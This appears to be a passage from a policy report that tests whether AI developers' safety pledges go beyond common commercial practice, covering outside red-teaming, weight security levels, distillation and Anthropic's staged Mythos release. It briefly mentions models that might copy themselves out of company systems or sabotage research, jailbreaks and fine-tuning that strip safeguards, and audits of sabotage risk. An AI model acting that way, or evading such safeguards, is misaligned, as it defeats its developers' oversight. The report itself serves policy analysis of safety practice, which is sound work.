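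Those answers to the Future of Life Institute include new information. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, whereas Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that it often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers. But the institute had no way to verify what companies told it, and the published answers contain inconsistencies. One question asked whether the company had released the same version of its model that it had tested. The answer in OpenAI's column describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeats Google's answer almost word for word, while the summary that the institute gave its experts lists the opposite answer for OpenAI. The questionnaire also lists GPT-5 as OpenAI's model, although OpenAI's answers describe GPT-5.5. Before counting an answer, an assessor should confirm which company and model it describes.

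Outside audits could settle such questions, because an auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal records, but so far they have supplied little evidence for comparing firms. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and those who get more usually work under confidential contracts. Published accounts often leave out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. The Future of Life Institute found no independent review of the developer's own safety evaluations for any of the nine models it examined. However, METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and Brundage and colleagues considered that review one of the first real audits of a leading AI developer. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help, since auditors will see unredacted documents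 and developers will have to publish a redacted copy of each report.

### Red-teaming and outside testing

Nearly all of the largest American developers do some form of red-teaming. All five American companies in the 2026 index had reported testing a recent model for its ability to help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Microsoft, which the index does not cover, had red-teamed more than 100 products by January 2025, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It is less clear how common the practice is outside the United States. The institute found no published tests of this kind by Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Z.ai indicated that it had run safety evaluations before release but gave no details.

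Fewer companies have outsiders test their models before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such testing, and the institute found no public information about outside testing at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI. The other four companies use outside testers in different ways.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
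| Deepest access for outsiders | Version with no filters or training to refuse | Version with filters off | Version with no filters or training to refuse | Unreleased version with its reasoning visible |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publishing findings from before release | Needs the company's approval | Company writes its own summary | Not stated | Allowed after company review |
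| Outside tests finished before broad internal use | No | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

If a normal model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. They can find out with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The timing of tests also matters, because a dangerous model can do damage inside the company before the public uses it. In its answers, OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills might be able to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research if it also had the inclination and could work alone for long periods. Even so, outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of OpenAI's own teams had begun using it.

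Many answers are missing, so F is a range. The low end is its value if none of the companies with missing answers follow the practice, and the high end is its value if they all do.

| Practice | Yes | No | Unknown | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Outsiders test the model before release | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 to 0.89 |
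| Outsiders get a helpful-only version | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
| Outsiders get more than two weeks of continuous access | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.22 to 0.89 |
| Outsiders finish before broad internal use | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.11 to 0.78 |
| Outsiders can publish pre-release findings without company approval | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 to 0.56 |

Only the first two practices count as common at both ends of the range. Whether the other four are common depends on the companies that don't disclose what they do. Most of these companies probably don't follow the practices, since a company that gave outsiders unusually deep access or the freedom to publish would have good reason to advertise it. Brundage and colleagues also found that testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks and sometimes last only days.

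### Is red-teaming mostly for show?

A survey that counts red-teaming as a safety measure assumes that red-teaming does some good. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed real cases and the research literature and concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", though they accepted that companies might use it effectively in private. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argued that the exercise is only a performance unless the company tracks the faults testers find, fixes them and checks that the fixes work. They also complained that testers focus on the model alone and neglect the product and the people around it.

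A deeper objection is that testing can never show a model to be safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, pointed out that testers can try only a tiny sample of possible inputs, and that any estimate of a model's reliability rests on assumptions about the rest. Attackers keep finding prompts that get past a model's training after red-teamers have finished, and further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo some models' safeguards. In their view, red-teaming helps companies make their safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, and so supports commercial development.

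However, testing can find serious faults without proving that none remain. Microsoft's approach also avoids part of the criticism, because its red team attacks whole products as a real intruder would. Still, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

Companies have reason to do some red-teaming without a pledge, whether it makes their products better or is mostly for show and reassures customers and regulators. The disagreement over whether it works therefore matters little for judging additionality. The critics' arguments are most useful for defining the measure. A company that wants only the appearance of safety has little reason to promise in advance that it will fix what the testers find or delay a release until it has. A pledge that includes such a promise is therefore more likely to be additional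 than one that only adds more testers.

A bare promise to red-team is therefore probably not additional at a large American developer, because nearly all of its peers do some red-teaming and the testing finds faults that would drive away customers. The same promise might be additional at a company like Mistral or DeepSeek, if its silence means it does little testing now. A promise of some outside testing is a borderline case, since four of the nine companies already arrange it. The strongest candidate is a promise to give outsiders a helpful-only version of a model for five weeks before staff use the model widely, and to let them publish what they find. No company in the index is known to do all of this.

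European rules could weaken that verdict. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give qualified outsiders enough time and access to test their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, so an assessor should check whether the pledging company has signed. If it has, the assessor should count only what the pledge adds to the code as new.

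### Weight security, where every peer has pledged

The study of the White House commitments covers enough companies to calculate F in full, but the result for weight security depends on which of two conflicting scores is used for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company kept the weights in a secure environment, ran a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who need it. Their text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, and their summary gives an average of 17 percent. In their table of individual scores, however, Palantir has all three practices, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies with zero.

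| Standard | F if Palantir scored zero | F if Palantir met all three |
|---|---|---|
| At least one practice | 5/16 = 0.31, common | 6/16 = 0.38, common |
| At least two practices | 3/16 = 0.19, not common | 4/16 = 0.25, common |
| All three practices | 0/16 = 0, not common | 1/16 = 0.06, not common |

Weight security is common practice if any score above zero qualifies, but not if a company must meet all three standards. If the threshold is between these, the answer depends on one company's score.

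F also depends on which firms count as peers. Wang and colleagues observed that some of the signatories hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. Of the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, five documented at least one practice, so counting only those six as peers raises F to 0.83. The exception was Meta, whose main model at the time was free for anyone to download. Even if weight security as a whole is common, one of its more demanding parts may be rare. Only Anthropic among the six documented an insider-threat program, so F for that measure is 0.17.

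All of these calculations include firms that made the pledge, which the rule says to leave out. All 16 companies had promised to protect their model weights, so leaving them out would leave no firms to count, and F would be 0/0. The figures measure how many companies documented a practice after promising it, not how many would have adopted it without the promise.

The same problem affects the figures on outside testing. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index committed to external red-teaming at Seoul (Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu). Only Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, and the institute found no public information about outside testing at either.

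An assessor can get around this in several ways:

- **Look at what firms did before the pledge.** An assessor of the White House commitments should count the companies that red-teamed before July 2023. Spelda and Stritecky cite research on red-teaming language models from 2022, so the practice was older than the commitments. But Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT appeared that November. The count might therefore be low, and the later growth could be due to the commitments, the popularity of chatbots or both.
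- **Test the details that nobody pledged.** The Seoul companies promised external red-teaming but did not specify access, length or freedom to publish. An assessor can count firms that give outsiders a helpful-only version without excluding the Seoul signatories, as long as they haven't promised it elsewhere.
- **Use the dates on which firms signed.** Apple joined the White House commitments a year after the first seven companies, so until July 2024 it could serve as a peer that had not pledged. If early signers improved their security in late 2023 and later signers did so only after joining, that would be evidence that the commitments mattered. Researchers would need to score each company at several dates to find out.
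- **Look at other industries.** Many businesses pay outsiders to try to break into their computer systems, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with such testers. This suggests that a software company would have commercial reasons to buy some outside security testing. It says much less about tests for biological weapons, which few other businesses have any reason to run.

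Each of these methods replaces the missing peers with something less similar, so an assessor should have less confidence in the result than in a direct count.

### Small numbers, silence and imitation

With only nine companies in the index, one company's decision can change whether a measure counts as common practice. Four of the nine arrange outside testing before release. Leaving aside the problem of pledges, if Mistral newly promised such testing, an assessor would find that four of its eight peers already do it, which is enough to make it common practice. If OpenAI, which is one of the four, made the same promise, the assessor would count only three of its eight peers, which is too few.

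The assessor can check for this weakness by removing each peer in turn. Removing one of the four companies from Mistral's peer group leaves three of seven, which changes the verdict. For tests of dangerous capabilities, five of Mistral's eight peers qualify, and at least four of seven still qualify after any one peer is removed, so that verdict is more reliable. When a verdict fails this check, it is better to report "four of eight peers" than to call the measure common practice, and to rely more on the investment test.

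Companies have good reasons to keep some practices secret, especially in security, where a detailed description could help a thief. Counting a company as lacking a practice because it hasn't disclosed it makes F too low and makes pledges look more additional than they are. The simplest remedy is to record each company as yes, no or unknown and report a range, as in the table on testing.

The assessor can narrow the range by asking whether a company that followed the practice would have said so. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find no evidence that eight of the 16 companies reward outsiders for reporting faults in AI systems. Such a program works only if people know about it, so silence is fairly strong evidence that a company has none. Silence also means more when a law requires the company to disclose the practice. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe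 how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. But silence about outside testing of xAI's Grok 4.1, the model in the 2026 index, means little because xAI published its documentation in November 2025, before the law took effect.

If the range is still wide, the assessor can estimate how likely each silent company is to follow the practice. Two companies in the index are known to give outsiders a helpful-only version, and five are silent. If each of the five has a 20 percent chance of giving outsiders one, the expected number is 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 3, and F is about 0.33. Firms may never answer questions about security in public, so a trusted organization could question each of them in confidence and publish only the totals.

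A pledge can lead so many other firms to adopt a practice that the pledge later looks unnecessary. Suppose a developer promises in 2024 to give outside testers four weeks with each model, when none of its seven peers does so. By 2026, four of them have copied the practice without making any promise. An assessor who counts in 2026 gets an F of 4/7, or 0.57, and concludes that the pledge adds nothing. The assessor should instead use the 2024 count, when F was zero, to judge the original pledge, and use the 2026 count only to judge whether renewing it would add anything.

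Safety policies have spread in a similar way. The first company published one in September 2023, and 12 had by December 2025. Ten of the 12 had promised at Seoul to publish one, so commercial motives alone can't explain the spread. To separate the causes, an assessor needs to know when each company adopted the practice and, if possible, to see internal records of why. If later adopters were copying the first company, its pledge had a larger effect than its own behavior shows.

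Practices can also become less common over time. In a human uplift trial, researchers test whether people with access to an AI model do better at a dangerous task, such as producing a virus, than people without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory ran one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Future of Life Institute found none for the newer models in its 2026 index, and no mention of one by OpenAI since GPT-5. Looking at several releases keeps an assessor from concluding that nobody runs these trials, based only on the latest models, or that leading companies run them routinely, based only on earlier ones. A pledge to run a trial for every major model could go beyond common practice even at a company that has run them before.

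## Security hardening judged by both tests

A developer has an obvious commercial reason to stop anyone from stealing its model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training, and pays only to run it.

Developers also protect their training methods and their customers' data. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some could be explained in a brief conversation. Customer data is a more ordinary problem, since a bank whose files leak from an AI company can sue or take its business elsewhere.

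Rival companies, criminals, disgruntled employees and foreign intelligence services might all try to steal a model. A rival that copies a model can take the developer's customers, and criminals can demand a ransom. A spy agency that quietly copies a model and uses it to hack other countries may cost the developer almost nothing. Developers therefore have the least commercial reason to guard against intelligence services, which are the hardest thieves to stop.

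### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted weights, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
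| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Weights in a few places behind a restricted interface, an insider-threat program, tests by elite hackers |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, audited hardware, four independent layers of defense |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

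The cost rises steeply with the level. Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of good industry practice, and many organizations outside AI had already adopted much of it by 2024. From level 4 up, a developer also has to give up speed and convenience. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about how much protection the top levels would provide. The most optimistic thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, and the most pessimistic thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

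RAND judged level 5 impossible in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assuming an attacker with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design cuts the research network off from the internet, and its limits on moving data might rule out training one model across distant sites. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to.

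Leading developers are well short of that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed a December 4 Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, described the same report as putting both companies below level 3.

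Anthropic's own description fits either version. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-3 protections should stop most attackers who lack state backing. The protections don't cover state hackers who use novel attacks, or employees with lasting access to the systems that process weights. RAND's level 3 does cover insiders, so a firm could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of RAND's, despite the similar names. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic had added by August that no other leading developer could stop those attackers either.

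### The firm's loss and everyone else's

A developer can charge high prices for a model only while customers have no cheap equivalent. Suppose its model is m months ahead of the best one that anyone can download, and that this lead earns it g dollars of profit a month. A thief who sells or publishes the model costs the developer at most m × g, because after m months customers could have downloaded something as good anyway. If a security measure lowers the yearly chance of theft by d, its private return is

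R = d × m × g

The return shrinks as downloadable models catch up. It also leaves out H, the harm that a thief or the thief's customers could do to other people with the model. The measure's yearly benefit to those people is d × H, and the firm collects none of it.

H could be large because a thief can remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that lead companies to release models carefully. According to the same report, there was no known case of weight theft that was both confirmed and public as of December 2025, so any figure for d is a guess. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, but a leak by someone who already had access is weak evidence about the chance of a successful break-in.

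The numbers in this example are invented. A developer earns $300 million a month from its lead. Moving from level 2 to level 3 would cost $40 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 15 to 5 percent. Moving on to level 4 would cost another $100 million a year and cut the chance from 5 to 2 percent. Half of that $100 million pays for guards, equipment and security staff. The other half is lost research, because 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year would lose 5 percent of their time to extra checks. The table gives N, the firm's net gain, for three leads.

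| Lead over downloadable models | Firm's loss from a theft | N for level 2 to 3 | N for level 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $3.6 billion | +$320 million | +$8 million |
| 4 months | $1.2 billion | +$80 million | −$64 million |
| 2 months | $600 million | +$20 million | −$82 million |

The firm has a commercial reason to reach level 3 in every row, so a pledge to reach it fails the investment test. It has a commercial reason to reach level 4 only if its lead is longer than about 11 months. But if its lead is four months and a theft would do $20 billion of harm to other people, level 4 would save them $600 million a year on average, six times what it costs the firm.

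A shorter lead also reduces the harm a theft does to others, since someone who can't steal a model can wait for a downloadable one. If the harm falls in proportion to the lead, a theft at a two-month lead does $10 billion of harm, and level 4 still saves outsiders $300 million a year. The harm may fall more slowly, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws, and a thief might do most of the damage in the first few weeks.

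The private return depends on who steals the model as much as on the lead. In the formula, every stolen model ends up competing with the original. If half of the thefts that level 4 prevents would be by spies who keep the model to themselves, the private return at a 12-month lead falls from $108 million to $54 million, and N falls from +$8 million to −$46 million. A publicized theft would also embarrass the firm and might bring stricter regulation, so the assessor should add something to the private return for avoiding that.

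The private return could rise a great deal as AI automates research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as this happens, developers will earn less of a model's value by selling access to it and more by using it to build the next one. A rival that stole such a model could speed up its own research, and the developer might lose a lead it would otherwise have kept for years. If g were $1 billion a month instead of $300 million, moving to level 4 would pay for itself at a lead of just over three months. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation whenever a developer's research comes to depend much more on its own models.

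### Distillation

A rival can get much of a stronger model's value without breaking in to steal its weights. It can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said the companies sent requests through several routes to get around American firms' terms of use, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of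 'malicious' AI distillation*).

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own efforts. The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, reported in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate, but the only fact that matters for judging a pledge is that American developers lose money from it, which is compatible with both accounts.

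Defenses against distillation are therefore weak evidence that a company is holding back for safety. If distillation cut the invented firm's lead from four months to three, the firm would lose $300 million. A $20 million defense would pay for itself if it had a one in 15 chance of preventing that loss. These defenses can look like caution because they include checking who customers are, hiding the model's reasoning and limiting access. Some observers suspect that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model to prevent distillation.

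Anthropic's tests of its own defenses show how the two motives overlap. According to ai.rud.is, the company shows users a summary of a model's reasoning, and for Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text between the model's actions. Anthropic tested these defenses by training other models on its transcripts. With the defenses in place, those models gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic would want these defenses anyway because coding is one of the main things it sells, but they also give the public some protection because hacking skill is dangerous as well as valuable.

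Distillation also changes the case for guarding weights. A rival that can distill a model has less need to steal it, and a developer that has already lost much of its lead to distillation has less to protect. If defenses against distillation work, theft becomes more attractive, as Anthropic has warned, so the developer has more commercial reason to strengthen its other security.

### Which measures commerce explains

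| Measure | Commercial reason | Likely verdict on a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Business customers ask for them | Not additional |
| Login keys, approved devices, a second person's approval for access to weights | They stop ordinary hackers and dishonest staff cheaply | Not additional |
| Limits on copying the model's outputs | They slow down rivals | Not additional |
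| Limits on how fast data can leave the network | Loose limits cost little, but strict ones slow research | Depends on the limit |
| Close monitoring of all staff and AI agents | It catches leaks of training methods, but staff may resent it | Uncertain |
| Weight access for only a few dozen people | It prevents leaks, but many researchers lose time | Probably additional |
| Isolated networks and custom hardware against state-level thieves | Small, unless the lead is long or a government pays | Very likely additional |

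Most of the ten security controls that Anthropic described in February belong in the first half of this table. They include hardware login keys, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. The company also tried to align its program broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover the handling of customer data and information security in general. A software company with no dangerous models might take much the same measures.

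Anthropic has been slower with the measures in the last row. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on many smaller improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The delay may have been sensible, since thieves look for the weakest point, but it is also what one would expect if the top levels of security cost a firm more than they return.

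The company's policy supports the same conclusion. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and it recommends RAND's level 4 for the industry. A firm that expected level 4 to pay for itself would have little reason to wait for its rivals.

The common-practice test gives the same division, with less confidence. The companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights averaged only 17 percent for documented practice, but secrecy may explain much of that. Nobody is known to have reached level 4, so F for level 4 is zero on the available evidence. It is usually a problem for this test that every peer has pledged, but it matters less here because pledges should, if anything, improve security. A count of zero among firms that have pledged is therefore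 strong evidence that firms don't reach level 4 for commercial reasons. It is weaker evidence about level 5, because firms can't adopt security measures that nobody yet knows how to build.

A pledge by a leading developer to reach level 3 is therefore probably not additional, while a pledge to reach level 4 probably is. However, if level 3 pays for itself, it is odd that two of the richest developers may not quite have reached it. Perhaps it costs more than outsiders think, or managers have been too busy with products. Either way, a pledge with a date could get a developer to level 3 some months sooner, and the assessor should credit the pledge only with those months.

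### Checking claims that firms keep confidential

Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten security controls listed in its August risk report and didn't say which six. A published list of controls is therefore poor evidence of a firm's security level. For example, a firm might require two people to approve access to model weights but leave an exception that lets an engineer bypass the rule.

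A company's admissions of weakness are more reliable than its boasts. Anthropic gains little with customers by writing that it can't stop state hackers. Its claim that no rival can stop them deserves more caution, because Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks and benefits from the comparison.

For anything more, an outsider has to see the confidential material and report a conclusion. Anthropic (2025) tried this with a pilot report on sabotage by its models. It showed the evaluator METR the passages that it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A security reviewer could work in the same way and publish answers to a short list of questions:

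- **Which attackers should the system stop?** The reviewer should use RAND's levels or an equally specific scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic only 10 percent for its thresholds on containing models, because it had set no precise security target.
- **What happened when testers tried to steal the weights?** The reviewer could report that eight testers spent ten weeks trying to copy a dummy file and failed, without revealing how they tried.
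- **How many people can reach the weights, and how many could a year ago?** A fall from 400 to 40 suggests a real sacrifice of convenience.
- **What did managers decide before the pledge?** If they rejected an isolated network as too expensive and approved it a month after the pledge, the pledge probably mattered.

The last question bears most directly on additionality, and an ordinary security audit would not ask it.

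Reviews like this may already exist in part, since the Financial Times report drew on security reviews of both companies. Until firms share them, an assessor can look for visible signs of effort. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. If the firms did so for their own reasons, the no-pledge scenario should include some defense against states, though not full level 4 security.

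Two states with an agreement would need stronger proof, because neither would trust the other's auditors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few data centers and protecting them against insiders in a way another party could verify. Few firms would do this for commercial reasons, since it would let a foreign government's inspectors near their most valuable property.

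### Whether government contracts pay for the highest levels

A skeptic could argue that level 4 isn't additional because governments will pay for it. Intelligence agencies want the best models and won't put secrets into an insecure system. RAND's level 4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data, and its level 5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret information. A developer that wants this business therefore needs some of the same measures. Such business already exists. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency.

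The reply can be right for a particular firm. At a four-month lead, the invented developer loses $64 million a year by moving to level 4. The move would still be worthwhile if it won the developer a contract that it couldn't win at level 3 and that brought in more than $64 million of annual profit. The assessor should ask whether the contract really requires level 4, and whether the firm had signed it or was seeking it before making the pledge.

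A contract may also lead a firm to secure only the agency's copy of a model. An agency cares most about the system that handles its own secrets, which might be a separate installation in a government data center. The developer's researchers would still work with the same weights on the company's ordinary network. RAND warned that securing one copy well doesn't help if a thief can reach a less secure one. So a firm could win the contract by protecting the agency's installation and still have a commercial reason to leave its research network at level 3.

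People who work on the problem don't seem to expect contracts to be enough for now. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) called for public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclosed that the company could profit from their recommendations. Researchers behind RAND's levels made a similar case in an essay for the think tank IFP, proposing a national effort to reach level 5.

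If a government did pay, the hardening could still be additional, but most of the credit would belong to the government. Suppose it offers $80 million a year to any developer that reaches level 4, and the invented firm accepts and then publicly pledges to reach level 4. The payment turns a $64 million loss into a $16 million gain, so the pledge adds nothing to the payment's effect. The payment passes the test because the firm would have stayed at level 3 without it.

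## Staged release judged by both tests

Holding back a model protects the public if the model is dangerous. It also saves the developer computing power, makes the model harder for rivals to copy and attracts attention. The developer's motives are harder to separate for staged release than for any other safety measure, because any of them could lead to the same announcement.

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce convincing misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* considered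 that fear overblown in hindsight. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The investment test can't settle that charge, because OpenAI wasn't selling its models in 2019 and gave up almost no revenue by waiting. By 2026 leading developers were earning billions of dollars from their models, so holding one back could cost them substantial revenue.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

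On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread to people who might use them for attacks that could severely harm economies, public safety and national security.

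Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After using the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but first it wanted safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

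On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations. By then the first participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

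Anthropic launched Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 went only to organizations that already had Mythos Preview, with access for selected biology researchers to follow. For either model, customers paid $10 per million tokens they sent and $50 per million it produced, two-fifths of what Mythos Preview had cost.

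### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic said it limited the release because the model was dangerous. Understanding AI suggested two other reasons: the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and it wanted to keep rivals from learning from its best model. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle" and repeating the GPT-2 episode. Several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic. They may have learned in 2019 that withholding a model attracts attention, or they may have long worried about misuse.

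| Explanation | Who gets access | Price | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Defenders of important software, even if they can't pay | Low or free for defenders | Better safeguards, or enough repaired software |
| Scarce computing power | Whoever pays most | High | More chips or a cheaper model |
| Protection from distillation | Trusted customers, but not rivals | Any | Defenses against copying, or a rival that catches up |
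| Publicity | Famous organizations | Free or cheap for them | A product ready to sell while interest is high |

The choice of participants best fits the explanation that the firm staged the release because of danger. A firm that was only short of chips would not use them to serve open-source maintainers who pay nothing. A firm that cared mainly about its lead over competitors would be unlikely to start with Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, although the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. But the list also suits a firm that wants publicity or future sales, because it includes many famous companies with large software budgets.

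The price is consistent with a shortage of computing power. Understanding AI quoted a leaked draft of the announcement that described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and the company had cut usage limits at busy hours. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for computing power to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in one quarter. He thought the company could buy the computing power it needed, though this might take a month or two. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5, which is close to that estimate, so a chip shortage could explain the delay.

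However, a firm that is only short of chips does not need to vet its customers, because it can raise the price or ration usage instead. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June, when it expected more demand than it could serve. It included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity. Customers did not have to show that they defended critical software to use it.

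The timing of Fable 5's release does little to show which explanation is right, because each one predicts a release at about that time. By June, the new safeguards were ready, as the danger explanation predicts. The lower price suggests that the model had become cheaper to run. Anthropic had also built a classifier against distillation, and it had less of a lead to protect because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April.

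The restrictions that remained are more informative. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need about the same computing power and have the same price, so scarcity can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but Mythos 5 only to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company updated both models in September and still limited the Mythos version to vetted partners. In October Anthropic expanded its vetting program to three tiers and moved Glasswing members into one of them. Publicity is a poor explanation for a restriction that lasted this long. Most likely, Anthropic feared misuse or being blamed for it.

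### Whether the danger was real

If Mythos Preview had turned out to be an ordinary model, publicity would be a much stronger explanation for its staged release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a way to use a known flaw to crash or take over a system.

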